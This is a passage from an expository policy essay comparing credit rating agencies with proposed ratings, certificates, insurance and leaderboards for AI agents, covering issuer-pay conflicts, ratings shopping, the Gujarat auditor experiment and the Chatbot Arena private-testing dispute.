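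White reaches a similar conclusion from the industry's history. Once regulators gave ratings "the force of law", banks could meet safety requirements by following the ratings instead of judging bonds themselves. Yet S&P's standard disclaimer told users not to rely on its ratings when making investment decisions.

Partnoy and White would both first remove ratings from regulations. Partnoy would replace them with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a riskier bond. White would let each institution choose its own advisers and have regulators review how it judged the safety of its bonds. He doubts that tighter regulation of the agencies would work as well, since it would raise costs, discourage new competitors and probably strengthen the three large firms.

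Neither Partnoy nor White discusses AI here, so any lesson for agents is an inference. If a law requires a certificate, or gives certified companies some protection in court, companies have a reason to buy one even if it reveals little about their agents. Software that rejects every agent below a certain score could have the same effect without any law. Partnoy also questioned proposals for a mutual fund rating system similar to the one for bonds.

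White's remedy would be fairly easy to adapt. A bank that used an agent would have to show its regulator how it had judged the agent, and could not rely on a certificate alone. Partnoy's remedy would be harder to adapt because investors do not trade agents as they trade bonds, so there is no market price to indicate an agent's risk. An insurance premium may be the closest substitute for that price.

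### One score cannot cover every task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, deals directly with agents, including agents that assign work to other agents. It distinguishes reputation, which is an agent's public record of reliability, from trust, which depends on the task and for which each user sets a private threshold. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of what a high-stakes task requires.

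Tasks differ in how much harm a failure would do, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. For example, an agent can revise a draft email but cannot take back a sent one. A general score can miss these differences, and it is easy to game because an agent can build a good record by accepting only simple jobs. Tomašev and colleagues propose addressing this with a portfolio of credentials, each signed by its issuer and limited to one context. Someone who needed a legal document translated could search for agents with a credential for that work.

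*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) illustrates the problem with two invented agents that offer to audit a financial program holding $10 million in assets.

| Agent | Debugging record | Security auditing record |
|---|---|---|
| α | 500 tasks, 92% successful, checked by automated tests | 10 tasks, checked by automated scanners |
| β | 50 tasks, 88% successful | 30 tasks, 85% successful, checked by experts |

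α would probably rank higher on a single score. It has done far more work, and its success rate in debugging is 92%, while β's rate across both kinds of task is about 87%. But the job is a security audit, and there is much better evidence that β is skilled at that.

Chishti and colleagues would therefore keep a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. Each entry would record how strong the check behind it was, with expert review counting for more than an automated scan. They have not tested this design in a working market, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet established how to measure the strength of a check.

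Separate cards also leave less evidence on each one. If β's audits were similar and independent, an 85% success rate over 30 audits would be consistent with a true rate of about 68% to 94%, at the 95% confidence level. The 500 debugging tasks establish α's rate to within about two and a half percentage points. A buyer may have to choose between a precise score for a different kind of task and an imprecise score for the kind they need done.

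### Where the positions are compatible

Supporters of grades can argue for more detail than a single number. Frazier's labels are specific to particular uses, and Hood's draft protocol lets an issuer break a trust score into parts such as behavioral history and peer reputation. Tomašev and colleagues would still let an agent with a high enough reputation score do routine work that is easy to reverse. The right format may depend on the reader, since software can quickly compare a hundred credentials but a person choosing an agent may need a summary.

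Weil and Fathom also agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Fathom criticizes an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors, and it concedes that competition works better for voluntary verification than for mandatory checks on catastrophic risks. For *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom interviewed people who assess AI systems. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said that a "pay-for-play business" would always appear less than impartial. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said clients cannot tell which assessors are competent. Buyers who need help judging an agent may therefore also need help judging its rater.

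Weil shares some of Partnoy's concern about legal privileges. He argues that if a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer will do what earns the certificate and neglect other ways to reduce risk. His remedy, mandatory insurance, would also give private judgments legal force, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not meet the requirement. But unlike a certifier, an insurer would have to pay when it misjudged a risk.

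Using many specific credentials would not solve the other problems. A company could still buy a credential from a lenient issuer, so Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning verifiers at random to prevent collusion. Their system would also use reputation cards to decide which agents get work and access to data, which would make the cards as hard to avoid as a legal requirement.

A voluntary scheme could meet most of these objections if it graded agents by task and the rated company neither chose nor paid the rater. But it would need another source of money, and credit rating agencies stopped relying on subscribers for income in the 1970s.

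### The questions that divide them

The remaining disagreements depend largely on facts:

1. Does payment by the rated company inflate its grade? Weil expects it to, but White notes that concern for their reputations apparently kept the agencies' conflicts of interest in check for about three decades.
2. Does the freedom to choose a rater inflate grades even when every rater is honest? White cites a theoretical model in which it does.
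3. Can anyone measure an agent's risk well enough to grade it? Brown calls agents "the hardest things to evaluate".
4. Would scores built from users' feedback avoid these problems, or would agents collect good reviews for easy work?
5. Do people understand what a letter grade covers, or do they read it as a general promise of safety?
6. Does a grade become less informative once laws or software act on it, as Partnoy's argument implies?
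7. Can reform repair a rating system that has failed? Frazier and Fathom both rely on safeguards, while Partnoy (2017), in *What’s (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, concludes that the reforms Congress passed in 2010 did not work.

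## Does payment by the rated company inflate the grade?

A rater paid by the companies it grades has an incentive to please them, but also to be accurate, because a company gains nothing from a grade that buyers no longer believe. Economists have tried to explain why the need to be believed stopped keeping credit rating agencies accurate, and to measure how much payment affects grades.

### A fee now against a reputation later

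After the crisis the agencies argued that they could not have inflated ratings deliberately, because their reputations were too valuable to risk. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this defense with a formal model in *Rating the raters* and found that it holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it inflates ratings with certainty when its reputation is good enough. A good reputation makes inflation profitable because investors accept a trusted agency's AAA without much checking.

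A much cruder calculation shows why the mix of income matters. Suppose a rater earns R from its ordinary business and could earn N more from a new product, but only by grading that product leniently. There is a probability p that someone exposes the leniency, in which case the rater loses all its income. Strict grading earns R. Lenient grading earns (1 − p)(R + N) on average, so leniency pays when

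N / (R + N) > p

The left side is the new product's share of total income. If the chance of exposure is 20%, a rater does better by staying strict when the product would bring in 10% of its income, but by giving in when it would bring in 60%. The same calculation applies if N is the income from one very large client.

Before 2007, both sides of the inequality shifted in favor of inflated grades. The agencies' revenue doubled in five years, mostly because of complex instruments, which raised the left side. Rising house prices kept defaults low, so a generous grade was unlikely to look wrong soon, which lowered the right side. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue more generally that the value of a reputation depends on fees, default rates and the competition to hire analysts, all of which change with the economy. Mathis and colleagues also found that the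 share of subprime securities rated AAA had risen over eight years, other things being equal. This fits their model, although agencies using bad formulas in good faith could have produced the same trend.

By this reasoning, a startup that only certifies AI agents is more exposed to pressure than an established auditor. BSI and Schellman have other customers who might leave after a scandal. A startup with one product and a few dozen clients has no other business to protect, though its founders may care about its reputation because they hope for thousands of clients later.

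### When S&P began charging issuers

Moody's and S&P, the two largest agencies, switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to test the effect of issuer payment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the higher ratings. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from those of Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

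In a 2011 summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a whole category. The increase lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit and so had more to gain from a better grade.

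*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same period but takes a more favorable view of issuer payment. It found that once issuers paid them, agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies that still charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The paper suggests that a contract with the issuer improves the flow of private information to the agency. If so, some of the higher ratings were correct.

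Better information does not easily explain why ratings rose only for the bonds with the most at stake, unless the issuers of those bonds also disclosed the most. Better information and bias may both have raised the ratings, since an agency can know more about a client and still favor it. A bias of a fifth of a rating category is small compared with the inflation in structured finance, where the agencies gave mostly AAA ratings to securities built from pools of BBB tranches.

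### Downgrades that cost the client money

Evidence from the 1970s may be a poor guide to the agencies today. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies more recent loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. The Walt Disney Company took out such a credit line in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have left its interest rate unchanged, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. The loan contract therefore gives a borrower much more reason to avoid some downgrades than others. If the agencies ignored their clients' costs, these differences would not affect their rating decisions.

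Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when a downgrade was more costly. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a 26% reduction from the average rate. The agencies were most reluctant to downgrade their most profitable clients. The study followed the same borrowers and agencies over time, so ratings shopping at the outset cannot explain the pattern. It also held during a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles, and it changed little between 2001 and 2016.

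The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged more interest when a downgrade would be costly to the borrower, and they were more likely to sell those loans. The funds that bought the loans did not demand the same compensation. Something similar could happen with AI agents if a large company's security team gives less weight to a certificate that the vendor paid for, while a small business accepts it without question.

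### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could expel anyone who filed false reports. But plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all.

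In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
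| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Typical fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Independent repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

To find false reports, independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the existing system, auditors often reported a figure just below the legal limit, which probably attracted less attention than a spotless result would have. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

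This is better evidence than any study of credit ratings can offer, because Duflo and colleagues assigned the rules at random and had a direct measure of the truth. But they introduced the changes as a single package, so the effect of ending payment by the plant can't be separated from the rest. They argue that each part depends on the others. Repeat measurements alone would do little if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. Random assignment would not get the measurements taken if the central pool paid too little to cover the work.

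The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI agents. A second engineer can visit the same chimney ten days later, but an agent's maker may have changed the agent by then.

### What the fee gives the rater access to

Payment by the rated company can also help a rater get information. Huang, Kraft and Wang's *Credit Rating Agencies and Accounting Fraud Detection* examines whether rating agencies notice fraud before the public does. It covers 177 cases between 1999 and 2018, all at companies rated by both S&P, which the rated companies pay, and the much smaller Egan-Jones, which investors pay. According to a summary by Huang and Wang, S&P took its first negative action 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones did, on average.

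S&P could draw on budgets, forecasts and loan agreements that clients shared under nondisclosure agreements, and its analysts visited companies and met their executives. Egan-Jones had to rely mostly on public data. The extra information gave S&P a small advantage. A standard fraud model that used neither agency's ratings classified 54% of companies correctly. Adding S&P's negative rating actions improved this by 2.5%, and adding Egan-Jones's improved it by 1%.

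Other comparisons gave mixed results. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, cite research in which Moody's was slower to reflect bad news than Rapid Ratings, a small agency funded by subscriptions. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three agencies that charge issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, but Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Since S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, knowing who pays is not enough to tell which of two raters is more trustworthy.

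The fraud study is a good reason to give raters access to private information, but a company can give a rater that access without paying it. Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could require companies to share some private information with every agency. AIUC-1's auditors now see an agent's production logs because the agent's maker has agreed to an audit. A law or a large customer's purchasing contract could require the maker to give the same access to an auditor paid by someone else.

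An investor-paid agency may also serve as a check on the others. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, studied how S&P's ratings changed when Egan-Jones began to cover the same companies. A digest by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, reports that S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk in a sample of 588 companies. S&P seems to have reacted only where Egan-Jones gave the lower rating, so it was not simply copying its rival. Xia concludes that the new coverage made S&P more concerned about its reputation. In the calculation above, a rival that publishes a lower grade raises p, the chance that someone will notice the leniency.

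Few investor-paid rating agencies exist. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a model in which these agencies produce more accurate ratings but never dominate the market, partly because some investors use the ratings without paying.

Investors can also be biased customers. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants acting as raters gave a company a higher grade when an important client owned its securities and a lower one when the client was betting against it. A business that had already built its customer service around one agent might put similar pressure on a rater it paid.

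### Ratings that stayed high after the fees had gone

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that mortgage ratings stayed inflated after there were no more fees to win, which should not have happened if fees were the cause. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost nothing after that. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind a widely followed set of subprime indices would lose principal, a forecast that turned out to be too optimistic. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 bonds investment grade, including 24 that it rated AAA.

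Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better. He partly blames issuer fees, because they had let S&P make money for decades without being good at analysis. But he thinks banning the fees would not bring the skill back.

Lucas's evidence rules out one motive, the hope of fees from new subprime bonds, but not others. S&P still rated other kinds of debt for the same banks, and each steep downgrade meant admitting that it had been badly wrong. Lucas also produced some of the UBS research he uses as his benchmark. Even so, he identifies a risk that would remain if someone else paid the rater. Even an honest rater will be wrong if nobody yet knows how to measure an agent's risk.

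Kashyap and Kovrijnykh offer another reason why bad ratings persist, which requires neither corruption nor incompetence. In their model, a rater has to work to learn whether a project is good, and nobody can see how hard it works. The best way to motivate it is to pay it most when its grade turns out to be right. But paying it to correct a wrong grade weakens its reason to be careful the first time, while paying it nothing for corrections leaves it no reason to look again. The best compromise pays too little for corrections, so they come late.

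In the model, a rater works less and makes more errors when the company orders and pays for the rating than when investors do. But investors order ratings too often, including when the information is not worth its cost, so which arrangement is better for society depends on how promising everyone thought the project was before it was rated. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh leave out ratings shopping and assume the company knows no more about its project than anyone else. Neither simplification suits AI agents, whose makers know far more about them than buyers do.

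### Who pays for assessments of AI

Payment biased ratings modestly in corporate lending, where agencies have many clients and defaults eventually expose their errors. It biased audits severely in Gujarat, where almost nobody checked the auditors' work. Most AI assessments are new, and few have a record of failures to check them against, so their source of funding matters a good deal.

Vendors pay for certificates. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC plans to provide the standard, the audit and the insurance for AI agents. Its investors include Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, whose models power many agents. Ownership has influenced raters before. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated companies more favorably than S&P did when Moody's two largest shareholders had important stakes in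 those companies. There is no sign that AIUC has favored anyone, and Mann is one investor among several, but a buyer comparing two certified agents would want to know about his investment.

A certificate that the vendor pays for may still have a benefit that a report paid for by the buyer would not. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, show in a model that raters design different products for different customers. Investors want to know what a company is worth, so a rater they pay concentrates on that. A company's insiders want a rating that also reflects how hard they have worked, and such a rating leads them to work harder. A vendor that closes security holes to earn a certificate is responding to this kind of incentive. But the incentive works only if the certificate reveals whether the work was done, which a lenient one would not.

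AI companies also buy evaluations. Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the public model ranking that HCS-25 weights most heavily. It publishes the ranking for free and sells evaluation services to businesses, including AI developers. Users' votes determine the ranking, so a paying developer cannot simply ask for a higher place. But Arena sets the rules for entering models and counting votes, and some of the companies those rules affect are potential customers.

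Donors fund some of the other ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which gives letter grades to AI companies but not to individual agents. The institute doesn't need the companies' fees, so it can give them failing grades without losing income. A skeptical reader might suspect a bias toward low grades, since they support the institute's campaign.

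The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, promotes independent audits of AI companies and works on audit standards. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026. The donors include AIUC and Fathom. AVERI does not audit anyone, so donors cannot buy a better grade from it. But AIUC would benefit if AVERI persuaded companies or governments that audits and insurance were necessary.

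Users have so far paid for very little rating of AI agents. The closest example is Loyal Agents, a research project of Stanford University and Consumer Reports on agents that act in their users' interests. Consumer Reports has tested household products for decades with money from its readers, which shows that a rater paid by buyers can survive even when some people use its ratings without paying. Agents would be harder to test this way because they change often.

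### Whether insurers would grade more accurately

Under Weil's plan for mandatory liability insurance, an insurer could employ the same specialists an independent verifier would, or hire an outside firm that would answer to the insurer rather than the developer. The government would set minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge AI models itself. Car insurers already support a similar system. Because they bear much of the cost of crashes, they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes safety ratings of cars.

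AIUC's founders make a similar case for agents in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Underwriting Superintelligence*, whose host has invested in the company. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues that an insurer wants requirements that are neither too strict, because customers would leave, nor too lax, because it would pay for the failures. How well this works for AIUC depends on whose money pays the claims. AIUC works with partners in the insurance industry. If they bear most of the losses while AIUC earns fees for audits and policies, its incentives are closer to those of the CDO managers, who earned more as their deals grew, than to those of a fire insurer.

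Even companies with their own money at risk misjudged CDOs. Ambac, a bond insurer, had promised to cover losses on them. Lucas reports that in November 2007 UBS estimated Ambac's likely losses on these guarantees at $4 billion, when Ambac had set aside $284 million for losses and had $5.6 billion of equity. The insurance group AIG sold similar protection on a larger scale and needed a government rescue in September 2008.

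Weil's own reasoning helps explain this, because he concedes that insurance does not encourage accuracy about extreme and very unlikely losses. An insurer collects premiums for years without a claim, and if the catastrophe comes, it goes bankrupt and cannot pay most of the bill. For such losses, it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Protection on the senior tranches of CDOs was this type of insurance. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the largest risks.

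AI agents present both kinds of risk. An airline's chatbot that promises a customer the wrong refund causes a small loss, unrelated to losses at other companies. A flaw in a model that thousands of companies use could hit all of them at once. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, an AIUC employee points out that an insurer covering a whole neighborhood has a stronger reason to prevent fires than any one homeowner, because it also gains when a fire does not spread. But the insurer also has to pay for every house if the neighborhood burns down.

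Many insurers are responding to this uncertainty by seeking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of these requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. AIG has also filed but says it has no current plans to use the exclusion. A few specialist insurers explicitly cover AI, but only up to limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

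The exclusions support Weil's idea in one respect. An insurer that cannot judge a risk has a reason to refuse it, whereas the rating agencies earned nothing from CDOs they declined to rate. But a buyer comparing two agents learns little when insurers decline to cover either.

Weil replies that insurers have often covered new risks before they had any data, citing satellites and the nuclear insurance pools formed under a 1957 American law. The nuclear example is less encouraging than he suggests. CSIS notes that private insurers would not insure commercial reactors at any price the power companies could afford until the government agreed to cover the largest losses. CSIS proposes preparing a similar federal guarantee for AI.

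CSIS also thinks that insurers cannot price AI risk because they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It therefore wants governments to license independent verification organizations to supply that information. Weil proposed insurance largely as a replacement for those organizations, but if CSIS is right, insurers would need them, and someone would still have to decide who pays them. If the developer pays, the verifier has the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency paid by the company it rates, and the insurer has to rely on its grade. If the insurer pays, the verifier's customer loses money when the verifier is wrong, but only up to the policy limit.

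## What happens when the rated company can choose its rater

Even a rater that resists all pressure from its clients can contribute to inflated grades, because a company that shops for ratings shows buyers only the best one. Fathom expects competition between raters to improve their work, but it also gives a company more raters to choose from.

### How honest raters produce inflated grades

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model a market in which no agency cheats and each rating is an unbiased estimate of an asset's quality. The issuer looks at several ratings and discloses the most favorable before it sells the asset, so published ratings are too high on average.

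Suppose an agent deserves 70 out of 100, and one rater gives it 65 while another gives it 75. The scores average 70, but the vendor publishes the 75. If raters' errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, two scores differ by 1.13σ on average, so the higher one overstates quality by an average of half that, or 0.56σ. The average overstatement grows with each additional score the vendor can choose from.

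| Opinions sought | Average overstatement | If σ is 4 points | If σ is 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 4.7 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 6.2 | 18.5 |

The last two columns show why shopping matters more for products that are hard to judge. Honest raters nearly agree about a simple asset, so a company gains little by seeking more ratings, but their opinions of a complex asset vary more, and the most favorable one can be far from the truth. Moody's and S&P, for example, disagree more about banks, which are harder for outsiders to understand than most companies, according to research that Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite.

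Certificates have a similar problem. If an honest assessor mistakenly passes an unsafe agent 10% of the time, a vendor that tries five independent assessors has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass.

A buyer who knew how many opinions a company had sought could discount its published grade by the right amount, but buyers rarely know. If they discount every grade, they penalize a company that asked only one rater, which gives that company a reason to shop too. A company gains less from shopping when raters make the same mistakes, because a second opinion will probably be close to the first. But buyers can still be misled in that case, because all the raters may be wrong together.

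Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that more competition among agencies would make the bias worse. Each additional honest rater moves the company down one row in the table.

### Shopping, catering and the growth of Fitch

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that agencies were more likely to downgrade structured finance tranches that only one agency had rated, and downgraded them more severely. Ratings shopping would produce this pattern, because the issuer of a single-rated tranche could have discarded less favorable opinions, although these tranches may also have differed in other ways. The finding suggests that having more agencies did not keep them strict, because an issuer could leave out the stricter ones.

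Requiring two ratings may not protect a buyer, because one agency may loosen its ratings to match the other. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013), a study of CDOs, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, the opposite of what pure shopping predicts. It also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upward, beyond what its own model supported, when its competitor used more lenient assumptions, a practice the paper calls catering. Investors had paid extra for CDOs with two ratings, even though the second rating partly reflected one agency matching the other's leniency.

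The two studies measured different outcomes on different sets of securities, so their findings can both be right. But shopping and catering need different remedies. A buyer worried about shopping can ask to see the opinions the company withheld, but this won't reveal catering, because the strict rater has already changed its grade to keep the business.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied ordinary corporate bonds. Fitch had a very small share of the market until a merger in 1997, but by 2007 it rated about a quarter of the bonds in a typical industry. Its share grew more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare them. According to Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's summary, ratings were higher and predicted defaults less well where Fitch was more active.

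Differences in which issuers used Fitch do not easily explain this. Issuers were more likely to have a Fitch rating when Moody's and S&P had rated their bonds relatively low, so Fitch's presence should have been associated with weaker bonds and lower ratings. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh think rating quality declined more broadly because the older agencies expected to earn less and so had less to lose by being lenient. But Fitch did not enter industries at random, and whatever attracted it to certain industries might also have affected ratings there.

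Issuers also used a third agency to break ties. If Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, it did not qualify, but a favorable third rating could change that. A 2012 study by Bongaerts and colleagues, also cited by Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, found that issuers were more likely to go to Fitch in this situation. Fitch could be completely honest and still help issuers more than investors, because issuers sought its rating when it could only improve the result.

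In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, even when companies don't shop for ratings, raters competing for business cut their fees and put less work into each grade because they earn less from getting it right.

Competition had the opposite effect when Egan-Jones began to cover companies that S&P already rated. S&P's ratings became more responsive to risk, probably because investors paid Egan-Jones, so a company could not suppress a low grade by taking its business elsewhere. The evidence therefore gives much more support to competition from raters that a company cannot avoid than to a market in which verifiers compete to be hired by the developers they verify.

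### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A company can also shop for a better rating from a single rater by submitting several versions of its product and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models now called Arena. Visitors compare two unnamed models, and a statistical model converts their comparisons into scores. Developers could enter unreleased models under code names, see their scores privately and choose which model to release.

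Singh and colleagues analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models. Shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting the vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this.

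To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different candidates for a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. On Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes and a 38-point lead about 55%, so small differences in quality can move a model several places.

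The paper also simulated the gain from testing more versions but reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Arena replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. It estimated that a developer testing 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was statistical noise.

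That is true, but shopping exploits noise. A developer that published only the score of 1069 would have gained 17 points over the identical copy. The arithmetic for honest raters also helps reconcile the two sides. If the copies' margins of roughly 21 points are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation (σ) is about 11 points. The expected overstatement for the best of 27 draws is 2.0σ, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 21 points too high. More votes would shrink σ, so Arena's estimate of 11 points is plausible. Neither calculation supports a gain of 100 points from luck alone.

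Arena is also right that fresh votes remove this kind of luck, because new voters judge the lucky version. Few other grades are corrected this way. For example, a certificate based on one favorable test stays favorable until someone tests the agent again.

Developers may also gain by choosing a version that really does score better. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note criticizing the simulation, argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. The argument holds if the best model on Arena is also the best for users. Singh and colleagues suspect that developers instead tune models to Arena's voters. When they trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

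The Llama 4 case gave the suspicion some support. In April 2025 Arena said the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking separately. More votes on the customized version would have made its score more precise without measuring how good the downloadable version was.

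Arena and its critics also disagree about whether access to private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated policy that favored a few large companies. Arena answers that it published its rules in March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as its systems can handle, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. But equal access would not make the published scores accurate, because every developer could then publish its luckiest result.

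Arena has since tightened some rules. The April 30 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), covers several of the disputed points.

| Issue | What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private results | Publish every score, with no retractions | Developers still receive them privately and may withdraw an unreleased model |
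| Number of versions | A public limit, for example three at a time | Several allowed, limited only by capacity |
| Scores earned before release | Covered by the ban on retractions | Marked preliminary until enough new votes arrive |
| Retired models | A complete public list | A public list of models retired from voting |

If a model is listed before its official release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. Arena removes the model if it differs. This addresses what happened with Llama 4. But Arena has not adopted the paper's first recommendation, so readers still cannot see how many versions a developer tried. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that a code-named model reaches the public ranking only if the company decides to release it. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualized revenue from selling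 evaluations to developers and other businesses had reached $100 million by June.

### How the vendor of an agent could shop

The Llama 4 case involved a model, not an agent. The examples below are hypothetical ways an agent vendor could shop for a favorable rating under the existing schemes.

The simplest way for a vendor to exploit this choice is to advertise one grade and ignore the rest. A vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate and a poor place in Adversa's ranking could put the certificate on its website and leave out the ranking. A careful buyer could still find the ranking online, but a buyer who sees no certificate may be unable to tell whether the agent failed an audit or its vendor never asked for one.

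A vendor could also choose between registries that weight the components of HCS-25 differently. In the earlier example, an agent with a weak Chatbot Arena component scored 60.3 under the default weights. A registry that gave that component no weight would score the same agent 87.4, so the vendor could gain 27 points by registering there.

A vendor could also test many versions of an agent privately, submit the one that scores best and then release an update. Quarterly tests like those of AIUC-1 would limit the benefit, as long as the assessor tests the version customers are using and uses prompts the vendor has not seen.

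The vendor could also choose a favorable configuration. To do well in Adversa's ranking, it could turn on every protection by default and then advise customers to turn off the ones that slow the agent down. Setup can change scores a lot even when the tasks are fixed. Reiter (2025) describes how an outside researcher ran a coding benchmark on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported, because OpenAI had set up the test differently. Reiter thinks the changes might be defensible but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

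Even a vendor that cannot choose its rater can decide what to disclose. Buck, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes the resulting dilemma for raters in a LessWrong forum post. If a rater makes its best guess about whatever a company does not disclose, a company with unusually bad results does better by hiding them. If the rater assumes the worst, the company can dismiss the grade as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated AI developers, gave Google a poor security rating because Google disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. Adversa assumes the worst when evidence about defenses is missing but is more generous when evidence about attacks is missing.

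### When the worst companies want the certificate most

Companies also choose whether to seek a grade at all. A company that has earned little trust on its own may have more to gain from a seal, and if the seal is easy to get, it will apply. So careless companies may seek certification too, although supporters of voluntary schemes usually expect only careful ones to apply.

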